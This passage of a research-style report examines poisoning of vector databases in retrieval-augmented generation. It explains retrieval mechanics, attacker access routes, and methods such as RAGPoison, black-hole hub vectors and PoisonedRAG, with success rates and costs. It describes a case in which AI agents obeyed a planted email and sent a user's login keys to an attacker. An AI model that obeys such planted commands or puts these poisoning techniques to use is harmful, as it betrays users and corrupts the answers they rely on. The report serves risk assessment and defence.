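# Vector-database poisoning in production retrieval systems: from proof of concept to real-world risk

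## How a retrieval system finds documents, and what poisoning it means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which answers from them. The model can then use material that was not in its training data, such as a client's files, a firm's product catalogue or yesterday's news, without being retrained. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that its training left out.

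Many RAG systems keep their documents in a vector database, which finds entries by similarity of meaning. Vector-database poisoning means adding or altering entries in that database to change the answers people get later. The attacker does not change the model or the user's question. Whether the attack works depends on the many steps a document goes through between its source and the final answer.

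### From a document to a database entry

*RAGPoison* (2025), a blog post from the software security company Snyk, follows the text of *Alice in Wonderland* through an ordinary set-up that consists of the chat application Open WebUI and the vector database Qdrant.

Software first gathers web pages, PDFs, tables or code and turns them into clean text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises keeping headings, timestamps and authorship with the text as metadata. The route from the source to the database is called the ingestion path. Anyone who can put text at the start of this path has document-level write, which means they can get a document indexed, but the system computes everything else.

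A whole book is too long to look up as one unit, so the software cuts it into chunks. Open WebUI split *Alice* into 179 chunks. According to OpenAI's documentation, its file-search tool defaults to chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with an overlap of 400, so almost every passage appears in two chunks. Chunks overlap because a cut at a fixed length can fall in the middle of a thought.

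An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. For *Alice*, each list had 384 numbers; OpenAI's tool uses 256. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a small distance between two lists suggests that the texts are closely related. When Snyk searched the book for "legal proceedings", the database returned the trial, and a search for "Alice siblings" returned the opening scene, where Alice sits beside her sister, although the word "siblings" does not occur there.

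Finally, the database stores the embedding with the chunk's text and some metadata. In the *Alice* example, the metadata included the file name, the account that created the entry, the chunk's position in the file, a hash (a short fingerprint of the content) and the name of the embedding model. Nothing in such a record shows whether the text is true. The hash can reveal a later change to the content, but not whether the text was already false when it was stored.

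### From a question to an answer

Snyk then asked for the name of the cat in the book. Open WebUI had the answering model, Google's Gemini, write three search queries, and searched with those instead of the question. They were about common cat names, popular cat names and cat name trends. The first still turned up the Cheshire Cat, and the last turned up a passage about Alice's own cat, Dinah. The final answer correctly named the Cheshire Cat and also mentioned Dinah. OpenAI's tool rewrites queries too. An attacker who tailors a document to the exact wording of a user's question may therefore be matching text that the database never receives.

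The system embeds each query with the same model that it used for the chunks, as Kim et al. (2026) explain in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, and the database returns the *k* nearest chunks, the top-k. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the paper behind many of the best-known success rates, write the score of a stored text $T_i$ for a question $Q$ as

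$$S(Q,T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the models that embed questions and stored texts (often one and the same model), and Sim is some measure of how alike two embeddings are. The common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers when one draws them as arrows from the origin:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

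The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Two arrows score 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the bottom is 1 and the score equals the top.

A two-dimensional example shows what a planted chunk does. Let the query be (1, 0) and let the search return the top 2 chunks. All the arrows below have length 1, so each chunk's score is its first coordinate.

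| Chunk | Embedding | Score | Rank before planting | Rank after planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 2 | 3, not returned |
| Planted | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | – | 1 |

Honest B's text and score have not changed. It drops out because the search returns a fixed number of chunks and the planted chunk now scores higher. Honest A is still returned, so the answering model has to generate an answer from one planted chunk and one honest chunk that disagree. A second planted chunk scoring above 0.8 would push out Honest A as well.

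The size of the database has little effect on whether a planted text is retrieved. Adding a million chunks whose vectors point in other directions would leave the top 2 unchanged. The planted text only has to outrank the few legitimate chunks on the same subject. This is why five planted texts per question were enough for Zou and colleagues in a database of 2,681,468 legitimate texts, a ratio of fewer than two in a million.

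Many production systems run a keyword search alongside the nearest-neighbour search and merge the two rankings, which helps with names and identifiers that embeddings don't distinguish well. Some add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each retrieved chunk and reorders or drops chunks. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) explains that similarity between embeddings is only a rough measure of relevance, and that a slower model can judge a short list better. OpenAI's file-search tool uses both keyword search and reranking by default. In a system with a reranker, a planted chunk must rank well in the reranking as well as in the initial search.

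The software then pastes the surviving chunks into the prompt next to the user's question (up to 20 chunks by default in OpenAI's tool), and the answering model writes its reply. In newer, agent-style systems, the model also decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues stress that the stages stay the same and only what controls them changes. One question may then trigger several searches, each of which is another opportunity to retrieve a planted chunk.

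### Three things that share the name "poisoning"

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, has an entry called *RAG Poisoning* that covers false or misleading information, hidden instructions and fake database entries. This grouping is reasonable for a catalogue but too coarse for judging risk, because attackers need different access for each variant and defenders have to look for different things.

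The simplest variant is a document that states something false as fact and contains no instructions. The model repeats the false statement because it is meant to answer from the documents. In a running example from Zou and colleagues, the attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that such a text has to meet. The retrieval condition is that the text must land in the top-k results for the question, and the generation condition is that the model must produce the attacker's answer when given the text. Meeting only one condition is of little use. When they planted bare copies of the question, the search returned them every time, but the system gave the attacker's answer to just 3% of the questions.

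Indirect prompt injection instead hides a command in content that the model reads, in the hope that the model will obey it. Since the chunks and the system's own instructions reach the model in one prompt, the model can treat a command inside a chunk as legitimate. If an assistant reads the command once on a web page and does not store it, no database is involved. The attack becomes vector-database poisoning when the ingestion path stores the command, because later queries can then retrieve it. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions reliably and with few false alarms. A false statement in ordinary prose contains much less that a detector could flag. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general mismatch: many defences look for text that stands out, but the newer poisoned documents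 are fluent and fit in with their surroundings.

The fake entries MITRE describes fall between these two variants. In these, a stored document contains a passage formatted, perhaps with an invented title, author and date, so that the model treats it as a separate retrieved document.

With tampered embeddings, the deception is in the numbers. In the two-dimensional example, someone with document-level write has to find a text that the embedding model places near (1, 0). Someone with vector-level write, the power to insert entries directly into the database, can enter (1, 0) and attach any text to it. Snyk did this to the *Alice* database, inserting 274,944 entries around the 179 original chunks, about 1,500 for each. Every entry carried the same text, which was unrelated to the book. According to the post, the method depends on control over the embeddings. Where the system computes them itself,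 as Open WebUI does for uploaded files, an uploader cannot choose which embedding a text gets.

These categories can overlap because false statements and hidden commands differ in how the text affects the model, while a tampered embedding affects how the text is retrieved. Snyk's demonstration combined a tampered embedding with a planted command.

Poisoning a vector database is different from poisoning training data. An attacker who corrupts training data changes the model itself, and the damage stays in the model's parameters even after the malicious document is removed. A poisoned database entry doesn't change the model. Once an operator finds and deletes the entry, later searches cannot return it, although a copy may remain in a saved conversation or an agent's memory. Zou and colleagues add that corrupting a model or retriever trained and released by a large company is hard, while planting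 a text in somebody's document store may be much easier. Xu and colleagues also list attacks that build a hidden trigger into the embedding model. These cause strange search results, but they belong with attacks on training because the embedding model is itself trained. Of the 64 papers in the survey that mainly propose attacks, 42 involve putting malicious content into the store before retrieval.

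### Success rate and injection budget

Two numbers appear in almost every experiment. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. With $M$ target questions, and $R_i$ for the answer that the attacker wants to question $Q_i$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the system's answer to } Q_i \text{ counts as } R_i\big]$$

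where the bracket contributes 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The word "counts" hides a choice. Zou and colleagues used 100 questions with short factual answers and scored a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply. That rule can credit a reply that mentions the false answer in order to reject it. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the rate for GPT-4 in one setting fell from 97% to 92%, and the rate for GPT-3.5 from 92% to 87%, while for Google's PaLM 2 it rose from 97% to 98%. These are modest differences, but they come from questions with one short answer, where judging is easy. Advice or a summary would be harder to score.

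An ASR is also conditional on the poisoned documents already being in the store and on somebody asking the target question, so an ASR of 90% does not mean that an attack on a given company has a 90% chance of success. The ASR also includes questions that the system would have answered wrongly without an attack. The default system of Zou and colleagues answered 70% of its target questions correctly when it was not under attack, so its ASR of 97% includes many such questions.

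The injection budget is the number of poisoned documents that the attacker may add per target question. It matters mainly in relation to *k*. Zou and colleagues allowed five planted texts and retrieved five, so if the search returns all the planted texts, the model receives no honest ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the PoisonedRAG method is effective only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. If the system retrieved 20 chunks, five planted ones could make up at most a quarter of the context. A per-question budget also assumes that the target questions are fixed in advance, so it is the wrong measure for attacks that target every future question about a product or a person.

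### Four grades of evidence

Claims about poisoning rest on very different kinds of events, which fall into four grades. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a similar scale of three levels, called technique maturity. Visitors to the ATLAS site can filter attacks by maturity level (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

| Grade | What happened | Nearest MITRE level |
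|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Researchers changed the answers of a system that they had set up themselves | Feasible |
| 2. Live product | Researchers changed the answers of a product in use | Demonstrated |
| 3. Outside attempt | People other than researchers tried it on a system in use | Realized |
| 4. Confirmed harm | An investigation tied an attack to actual damage | Realized |

Two of MITRE's levels match these grades only loosely. "Demonstrated" covers exercises on any realistic system, including a staged copy that no customer ever used. "Realized" means that a threat actor used the technique in a real incident, whether or not damage followed, so it spans the last two grades.

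A higher grade means that the evidence is closer to real damage, but not that the measurement is better. Laboratory studies produce rates with known denominators, but the systems they test may not resemble any in actual use. A single confirmed incident proves that poisoning can happen but does not provide a rate. Internet scans and surveys are not graded, because scans count the databases an attacker could reach and surveys record what people believe or report.

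In the July 2026 release of its *ATLAS* catalogue (2026), MITRE rates RAG poisoning as "Demonstrated". It gives a higher rating to some related techniques, including data theft through an AI agent's tools. The lower rating is weak evidence that attackers have not used RAG poisoning, because people are used to chatbots making mistakes, and someone who gets a wrong answer has little reason to look for a planted document.

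## Threat models and demonstrations: what access an attacker needs

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Papers on poisoning usually assume that the attacker can already get text into the database. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who adds one document for each target question, and treats whether a particular deployment would allow that as "outside the scope of the evaluation". An organisation that runs a RAG system needs to answer this question for its own deployment, because the answer is very different for a chatbot that reads the open web and an assistant that reads one team's files.

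### Six conditions that must all hold

A planted document does harm only if the following things happen in order:

1. The attacker can write somewhere that the ingestion path reads.
2. The ingestion path accepts the text and indexes it.
3. A real user asks a question for which the search returns it.
4. The reranker, if there is one, keeps it.
5. The answering model adopts it.
6. Someone acts on the answer before anyone finds the document.

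Let $p_i$ be the probability that condition $i$ holds, given that the earlier ones do. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6$$

If each factor were 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, the product would be 0.26. An ASR covers only the middle of this chain, since the researchers plant the documents and ask the questions themselves. The formula describes one document and one question, but a planted document stays in the store until someone removes it. Every further user who asks gives the attacker another chance, so the overall chance of success can become high even if the chance per question is low.

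Some demonstrations skip the third condition as well. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, criticise earlier work on indirect prompt injection for this. In one set-up, earlier researchers put the command in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email. In another, the malicious text was the only one of its kind in a store built for the test. When Chang and colleagues planted a single command in each of 11 public test collections, which held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and ran 100 ordinary queries on each, the command never reached the top 5 results.

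That result offers limited reassurance because the planted text was a general order to reply "Yes", unrelated to any of the questions, so a similarity search was unlikely to return it. A false statement about a question's subject would be much more similar to the question. The result does show that a hidden command needs something extra to be retrieved. Chang and colleagues put a short string of tokens in front of the command and improved the string by trial and error, using only the embedding model's public interface. With 5 to 10 tokens, the search returned the command almost every time on seven of the collections. This cost $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's small embedding model.

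Zou and colleagues' retrieval and generation conditions correspond to the third and fifth links. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, extend the retrieval condition so that the text must also score well with the reranker. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, likewise define success over the whole pipeline. None of these tests covers the sixth link, which depends on how quickly people notice the poisoning. As tianpan.co's blog post *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* points out, poisoned text causes no crash or error message, so somebody has to realise that an answer is wrong.

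### Six ways to write, ranked by privilege

The first condition depends on who the attacker is. The table starts with the route that requires the least privilege.

| Route | Who has it | What it permits | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone | Text that the system may or may not pick up, at a time the attacker doesn't control | The page itself, often with an edit history, but on somebody else's site |
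| User-submitted content (tickets, uploads, reviews, email) | Customers, applicants, anyone with the address | Text sent to one chosen organisation | An account or sender, a time and usually the original submission |
| Shared workspaces and wikis | Staff, contractors, invited guests | New pages, and changes to pages that colleagues already trust | A named account and a version history |
| Compromised upstream source | Whoever publishes, or breaks into, a data set or model that the operator imports | Many entries at once, sometimes with ready-made embeddings | Changes at the supplier; inside the organisation, only a routine import |
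| Database credentials | Administrators, connected applications, anyone with a leaked key | Reading, adding, changing and deleting entries, with embeddings of one's own choosing | Database logs, if someone has switched them on, and entries with no source document |
| Control of the server | System administrators, successful intruders | All of the above, plus the embedding model, the system's instructions and the logs | Logs on the machine, which the intruder may be able to erase |

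In the first route, the attacker edits a publicly editable site or posts in a forum, and the system later indexes the page. This route is open to the most people and gives them the least control. Yang and colleagues rely on it, as does *RefineRAG* (2026). It works only against a system that takes in public pages, so it does not affect an assistant that answers from a firm's own contracts unless someone in the firm saves the page to the contracts folder.

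Email belongs with user-submitted content because anyone who knows an address can send a message to it. Chang and colleagues connected a group of AI agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to a mailbox and planted one email among many legitimate ones on the same subject. The user then asked for a summary of an ordinary office procedure, and did not have to open or mention the planted email. In about 80% of trials, the agents executed a script from that email that sent the user's login keys to the attacker.

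In a shared workspace, an attacker can gain more by editing an existing page than by adding a new one, because the existing page probably already ranks well for questions about its subject. But the attacker gives up anonymity, at least if the account is really theirs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites demonstrations against Microsoft's and Google's workplace assistants that each needed only one document.

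A compromised upstream source does not fit the table's order, because the attacker needs no access to the target yet can gain the same powers as someone who holds the database password. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, point to data sets with precomputed embeddings on platforms such as Hugging Face. Developers often load these without recomputing the embeddings, so whoever uploaded the data set has chosen the vectors. The attacker in *DisarmRAG* (2025) instead alters the embedding model so that a chosen question retrieves a planted instruction, then republishes the model in a public repository as a drop-in replacement. That attacker must still get the instruction indexed through one of the other routes.

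Someone who controls the server has little need to poison the database, because they can rewrite the system's instructions or answers directly. An intruder who expects to lose access might still add poisoned entries, since these would remain afterward.

### Writing text and writing vectors

The first three routes give an attacker document-level write access, and the last two give vector-level write access. An upstream source can give either. An attacker with document-level access has to meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition with the same text. The two conditions can conflict, as they did for Zou and colleagues' bare copies of the question.

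An attacker who can write vectors directly can make a text both easy to retrieve and natural to read. Li and colleagues first choose a position in embedding space, then attach a text to it. The text can be as bland and fluent as the attacker likes, so a filter for strange wording has nothing to detect.

A careless design can give part of this freedom to people who can only submit text. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a study by Park at the security company Trend Micro, demonstrates attacks with Pandora, a test agent connected to a sample database. In the poisoning scenario, each stored record has a title and some content, and the service computes the embedding from the title alone. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits a feedback form or comment with an innocent title and a command hidden in the content. When another user asks for something with a similar title, the search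 returns the record, and the software passes it, including the command, to the model that summarises results.

Because only the title counts for retrieval, the attacker can write anything in the content without moving the record in embedding space, and needs no string of odd tokens. Park lists phishing emails, data theft and unauthorised commands as possible consequences, but gives no success rates, and the agent was Trend Micro's own. This is laboratory evidence under the grades used here. It shows that text entered in a public form can reach an answer given to another user, but not how many products embed their records this way.

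### What the attacker has to know

Researchers call an attacker "white-box" if they can inspect the models inside the system and "black-box" if they can't. Black-box attackers vary widely in what they know, so success rates from two black-box attacks may not be directly comparable. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker as unable to inspect the retriever or send it queries. The black-box attacker in *Cordon-MAS* (2026) knows the type of retriever, the preprocessing steps and the family of the answering model. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker knows neither the subjects users ask about nor their exact questions.

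The most common assumption, made in 33 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed, is that the target questions or records are fixed in advance and known to the attacker. An outsider can often guess the subject of a question. A bank's customers will ask about fees, and a help page or public forum will show what else they ask. The exact wording is harder to guess. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned texts written for one phrasing against rewordings of the same questions. Success rates for earlier methods fell by a further 40–50%. The paper's own method lost only 7%, because the model that writes its poisoned texts had been trained to cope with several phrasings of each question. Not knowing the wording therefore hinders attackers who use older methods, but is much less of an obstacle to one who prepares for it. MIRAGE extends this approach by generating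 a range of plausible questions about a fact and writing for all of them.

Knowing the correct answer is a smaller hurdle. The attacker needs it mainly to choose an answer that is false but still believable. Public facts are easy to look up, but learning a firm's internal prices or procedures takes an insider or someone who can ask the assistant before poisoning its database.

Products rarely name their embedding model, and until recently it was unclear whether an outsider could identify it. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) show in *The TellTail of Embeddings* that an outsider can do so by asking the system questions. An odd string of tokens can pull a query towards an unrelated subject under one embedding model but not under another. For each of 19 candidate models, they built ten queries that should return passages about Harry Potter under that model only, and asked the assistant to describe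 what it had retrieved. If the description was all about Harry Potter, they concluded that the system used that model. This took 190 queries and gave the right verdict for 92.5% of 53 systems, each running a different embedding model.

The 92.5% accuracy comes from 53 trials. In 34 of them, the model in use was not among the 19 candidates, so always answering "unknown" would have scored 64%. Garra and colleagues made only four mistakes, and even if all four fell among the 19 known models, they named at least 15 of those correctly. They also fingerprinted Open WebUI successfully. Identification is easier where the product shows its sources, and 20 ordinary queries sufficed when the full ranking was visible. The attacker must be able to query the system, which anybody can do with a public chatbot but few outsiders can do with an internal assistant. A burst of 190 queries ending in gibberish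 would also stand out to anyone reading the logs.

An attack can fail on most queries if the attacker guesses the wrong embedding model. When Chang and colleagues built their token strings on a small open model, the search returned the planted text for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's embedding model. Strings built on OpenAI's model did far better elsewhere, averaging 74% across the models tested. An attacker who can't identify the model can improve the odds by choosing a good substitute, or by writing text for several models at once, as Hu and colleagues do.

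Yang and colleagues consider both possibilities for the reranker. Their stronger attacker knows which reranker is in use and has a copy of it. They argue that this is realistic because rerankers are often small and publicly available. A public reranker is easy to obtain, but the attacker still has to learn which one the target uses. Nie and colleagues let the attacker either use a substitute from the same family or read the reranker's scores. A typical chat product shows the user only an answer and perhaps some sources, so an ordinary outsider can't see those scores.

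Operators set the chunk size, and Hu and colleagues describe how they tune it on test questions, a process an outsider cannot observe. An attacker who doesn't know the size risks having a planted text split in two. But many operators keep the default, which is documented, and an assistant that displays the passages it used also reveals roughly how long they are. Hu and Nie both assume the attacker doesn't know the chunk size, so they write texts in which each fragment can carry out the attack on its own.

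The attacker also can't see the honest chunks that a poisoned chunk must outscore. Chang and colleagues measured the threshold for reaching the top 5, which is the fifth-ranked honest chunk's similarity to the query. In MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, this threshold averaged 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. In a small medical collection, it was about 0.64 and the attack never failed. A subject is harder to poison when an organisation has many good documents about it.

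Defence papers make their own assumptions about an attacker's access and knowledge. *RAGSentinel* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the target question, the retriever's family and the subject of the database. This is a prudent assumption when designing a defence, but a worst case when estimating how often attacks will succeed.

### RAGPoison: surrounding every chunk

An attacker with read access to the database can answer most of these questions. Anyone who could read the records in the *Alice in Wonderland* database that Snyk attacked knew the competing records, the chunk size and the retriever without guessing.

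The RAGPoison attack doesn't need the name of the model. Snyk read the embeddings of all 179 chunks and surrounded each with near-copies. For each of the 384 numbers in an embedding, the script made four new vectors by raising or lowering that number by 0.0001 or 0.00001. That gives 4 × 384 = 1,536 new entries per chunk, and 179 × 1,536 = 274,944 in total. (Snyk's post mistakenly gives 1,152 per chunk, which is 3 × 384 and doesn't match its own total.) Generating and inserting the entries took about 80 seconds.

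The reason for surrounding a chunk is that an exact copy of its embedding would only tie with it. A near-copy can win. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the query was (1, 0) and Honest A, at (0.8, 0.6), scored 0.80000. Here is what happens to entries placed 0.0001 away from it:

| Entry | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80000 |
| First number raised | (0.8001, 0.6) | 0.80004 |
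| First number lowered | (0.7999, 0.6) | 0.79996 |
| Second number raised | (0.8, 0.6001) | 0.79995 |
| Second number lowered | (0.8, 0.5999) | 0.80005 |

Two of the four planted entries score higher than the honest chunk. Which two depends on the query, but the attacker doesn't need to know in advance because the entries cover both directions. The same holds along nearly all of the 384 real axes, so roughly half of the 1,536 planted entries, about 770, score higher than the chunk they surround. A search that returns 5 chunks, or even 20, therefore doesn't include the honest one.

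This is why the attack needs both kinds of access. An attacker who couldn't read the stored embeddings wouldn't know where to put the entries that surround them. Snyk calculated that filling the whole space with a regular grid instead would take longer than the universe is likely to last. The attacker also needs vector-level write access to choose where each entry goes. Open WebUI always gives the same text the same embedding, so uploading the command 274,944 times through the normal interface would put every copy at the same point, far from most of the book. Snyk therefore had to bypass Open WebUI and connect to the database directly. The attack also becomes less effective as documents are added, because the new ones have no planted entries around them.

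The database grew from 179 entries to 275,123, and all the new ones carried the same text. Anyone who checked the entry count, the storage bill or a random sample of records would have noticed. Against a store of a million chunks, the method would require about 1.5 billion entries, which would take five days at Snyk's speed. A patient attacker would be more selective. Surrounding ten chunks about one product takes 15,360 entries, and an attacker who can predict the question could embed it and insert a handful of entries at that exact position. Vector-level poisoning therefore doesn't require the 274,944 entries added in this demonstration, and the absence of a sudden increase in entries does not rule it out.

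The fifth condition held only for the older of two models. The planted text told the model to ignore its task and return a single word. Gemini 2.0 did so, but Gemini 2.5 did not, even though the planted text had reached its prompt. Snyk attributes the newer model's resistance to its built-in protections. Both models are now old. A model that ignores a planted command may still treat a false statement as true, which Snyk did not test. Ignoring the command also does not restore the genuine chunks that the planted ones pushed out, so the assistant would have had to answer questions about *Alice* without text from the book.

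### Black holes: entries that come back for almost everything

RAGPoison fills the store with entries because it tries to cover every direction from which a query might come. The Black-Hole Attack, developed by Li and colleagues, needs fewer entries. It places them at positions in embedding space that are close to an unusually large number of others. An entry placed there, called a hub, is retrieved for many unrelated queries.

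The best position is the centre, the average of all the stored vectors. Suppose that the $n$ stored vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent draws from one distribution, let $c$ be their average, and let $V$ be their total variance, summed over all axes. Then the expected squared distances are

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = 2V, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_i - c\rVert^2 = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)V$$

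In squared distance, a stored vector is only about half as far from the centre as it is from another stored vector, because two stored vectors each deviate from the centre in their own way and those deviations add up.

On average, a vector is closer to the centre of the distribution than to another vector in any number of dimensions, but this helps the attacker only when there are many dimensions. A search returns the nearest entry, and with few dimensions another vector is often closer than the centre by chance. Suppose the vectors follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 on each axis. In 10 dimensions, the typical squared distance from a vector to the centre is 10. The squared distance between two vectors averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 9, so many pairs are closer than 10. In 384 dimensions, the typical squared distance to the centre is 384, while the distance between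 two vectors averages 768 with a standard deviation of only 55. A pair would have to be seven standard deviations closer than average to match the centre, which practically never happens. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The centre was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions, but it usually was in 100 or more, at least in small groups of vectors.

With cosine similarity the argument is even shorter. Scale all vectors to length 1, let $c$ be their average and $h$ the vector of length 1 that points the same way. For any query $q$ of length 1,

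$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(q,x_j) = \lVert c\rVert\,\cos(q,h)$$

The left side is the average score of the stored entries. Since $\lVert c\rVert$ is less than 1, an entry at $h$ scores above that average for every query to which it is at all similar. To be returned, it must also outscore the best honest entries, which it does when the honest scores stay close to their average.

Normally no vector lies at the centre to gain this advantage, because hardly any real text has the average meaning of all the others. An attacker who can write vectors directly can put one there.

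Texts in real collections cluster by subject rather than forming a single bell curve, so the overall centre may be far from every cluster. Planted entries at the overall centre, amounting to 1% of the collection, took about 30% of the top-10 places. Li and colleagues therefore divided the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and put entries at the centre of each. In HotpotQA, a collection of Wikipedia passages, the planted entries then took 65–81% of the top-10 places, depending on the embedding model and the type of index. In MS MARCO they took 30–58%, so the paper's general figure of roughly 80% describes its most favourable case.

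Two of the paper's terms can mislead. Its "attack success rate" of up to 94.4% counts a query as a success if at least one planted entry appears in the top 10, which is a much weaker requirement than a success rate based on the answer. The "small number" of planted vectors is small only as a share of the database. HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages, so 1% is about 52,000 entries, compared with five per question in PoisonedRAG. In return, the black-hole attacker affects most questions without knowing any of them.

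Li and colleagues tested four levels of access. The first three figures are for HotpotQA with one embedding model, and the last is the range across three other collections.

| What the attacker has | How the entries get in | Share of top-10 places |
|---|---|---|
| All stored vectors | Direct write to the database | 77% |
| A tenth of the stored vectors | Direct write to the database | 62% |
| No stored vectors, but the same embedding model and public lists of questions | Direct write to the database | 93% |
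| A public data set with ready-made embeddings | The victim downloads the altered data set | 71–76% |

The attacker who could not read the database did best. Questions resemble other questions in form, so the embeddings of public question lists are closer to those of users' questions than the embeddings of the stored documents are. The method failed on 4 of 14 collections, all of which had questions and documents with very similar embeddings. This attack does not require reading the database, but three of the four paths require write access to the vectors themselves. The fourth does not, but it depends on someone importing the data set without checking it.

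The effect on answers was smaller than the effect on retrieval. Li and colleagues poisoned the database of an existing question-answering system and measured how well its answers matched the correct ones, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder set of questions. These scores measure the loss of accuracy, not how often the system said what the attacker wanted.

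Hubs also occur in image search. Habler and colleagues cite an experiment in which one manipulated item, built with 100 sample queries, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. The attacker altered the item itself and let the system compute the embedding, so server-side embedding is less of an obstacle when people can upload images.

Counting how often each entry is retrieved can also expose planted ones. Habler and colleagues report that planted hubs appear in the results for 20–50% of queries or more, against an expected 2–5% for ordinary documents. Li and colleagues tried a similar count, using a sample of the stored vectors as test queries and deleting entries that were retrieved too often. This cut the planted entries' share of top-10 results from 77% to 7% when the attacker had full read access, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker had worked from public question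 lists, because the test queries resembled documents and those planted entries were placed to match questions. Recomputing every embedding with a new model would remove all the planted vectors, but Li and colleagues consider that too expensive to do often.

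## Experiments on basic pipelines: how the high success rates were obtained

RAGPoison and most versions of the Black-Hole Attack need write access to the vectors. The success rates that made RAG poisoning well known come from experiments that assume a weaker attacker, who can only get text indexed, and use the simplest kind of pipeline, without a reranker.

### PoisonedRAG: a text in two parts

Zou and colleagues write one part of the text to meet the retrieval condition and another to meet the generation condition, then join the two.

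The attacker creates the persuasive part first, using GPT-4 to write about 30 words that present the attacker's answer as fact. The attacker then asks a model the target question with only those words as context. If the model gives a different answer, GPT-4 writes a new version, up to 50 times. On average, this took between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts per text.

The other part gets the text retrieved. In the black-box version, it is a copy of the target question, because the question is most similar to itself. In the white-box version, a method called HotFlip starts from the question and uses the retriever's parameters to find token swaps that raise the similarity score of the whole text. This takes about 26 seconds per text.

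Zou and colleagues tested both versions on Natural Questions (Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (whose questions combine several facts) and MS MARCO. They drew 100 questions from each, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to every one, planted five texts per question and retrieved five. The results for the black-box version were:

| Collection | Honest passages | Correct answers without an attack | Planted share of the top 5 | ASR with PaLM 2 | ASR across eight models |
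|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 96% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 100% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89% | 91% | 89–96% |

Knowing the retriever's parameters helped surprisingly little. The white-box version had an ASR of 74–99%, and with PaLM 2 on HotpotQA it did worse than the black-box version (94% against 99%). Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's swaps sometimes damage the text's meaning, and that putting a question at the front also makes the model more likely to give the attacker's answer.

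The planted texts had almost no effect on other questions. Across 1,000 of these, the search returned a black-box text for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. An operator who spot-checks the system with their own questions would probably notice nothing.

### Five planted texts for five places

The share of retrieved passages that were planted (fourth column) explains most of the ASR (fifth column). On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model received, on average, one genuine passage for every five questions. On HotpotQA it received almost none. An ASR of 97% under these conditions mainly shows that a model told to answer from its context will do so when the whole context agrees.

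Zou and colleagues also manually set how many of the five retrieved texts were poisoned. On Natural Questions, the ASR was 48% with one black-box text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. These results don't fit well with the claim in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG is effective only when planted texts outnumber correct ones.

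A count in the same paper helps explain why a single planted text can be so effective. The paper examined the top 5 passages retrieved for 50 Natural Questions queries with no attack under way. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the right answer, and the rest were only about something similar. When one planted text is among the five, therefore, only one or two of the other four may contradict it.

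Retrieving more passages weakens the attack only gradually. When Zou and colleagues raised *k* to 50 on HotpotQA and kept the number of planted texts at five, those texts made up a tenth of the context and the ASR was still 41%.

### One document per question

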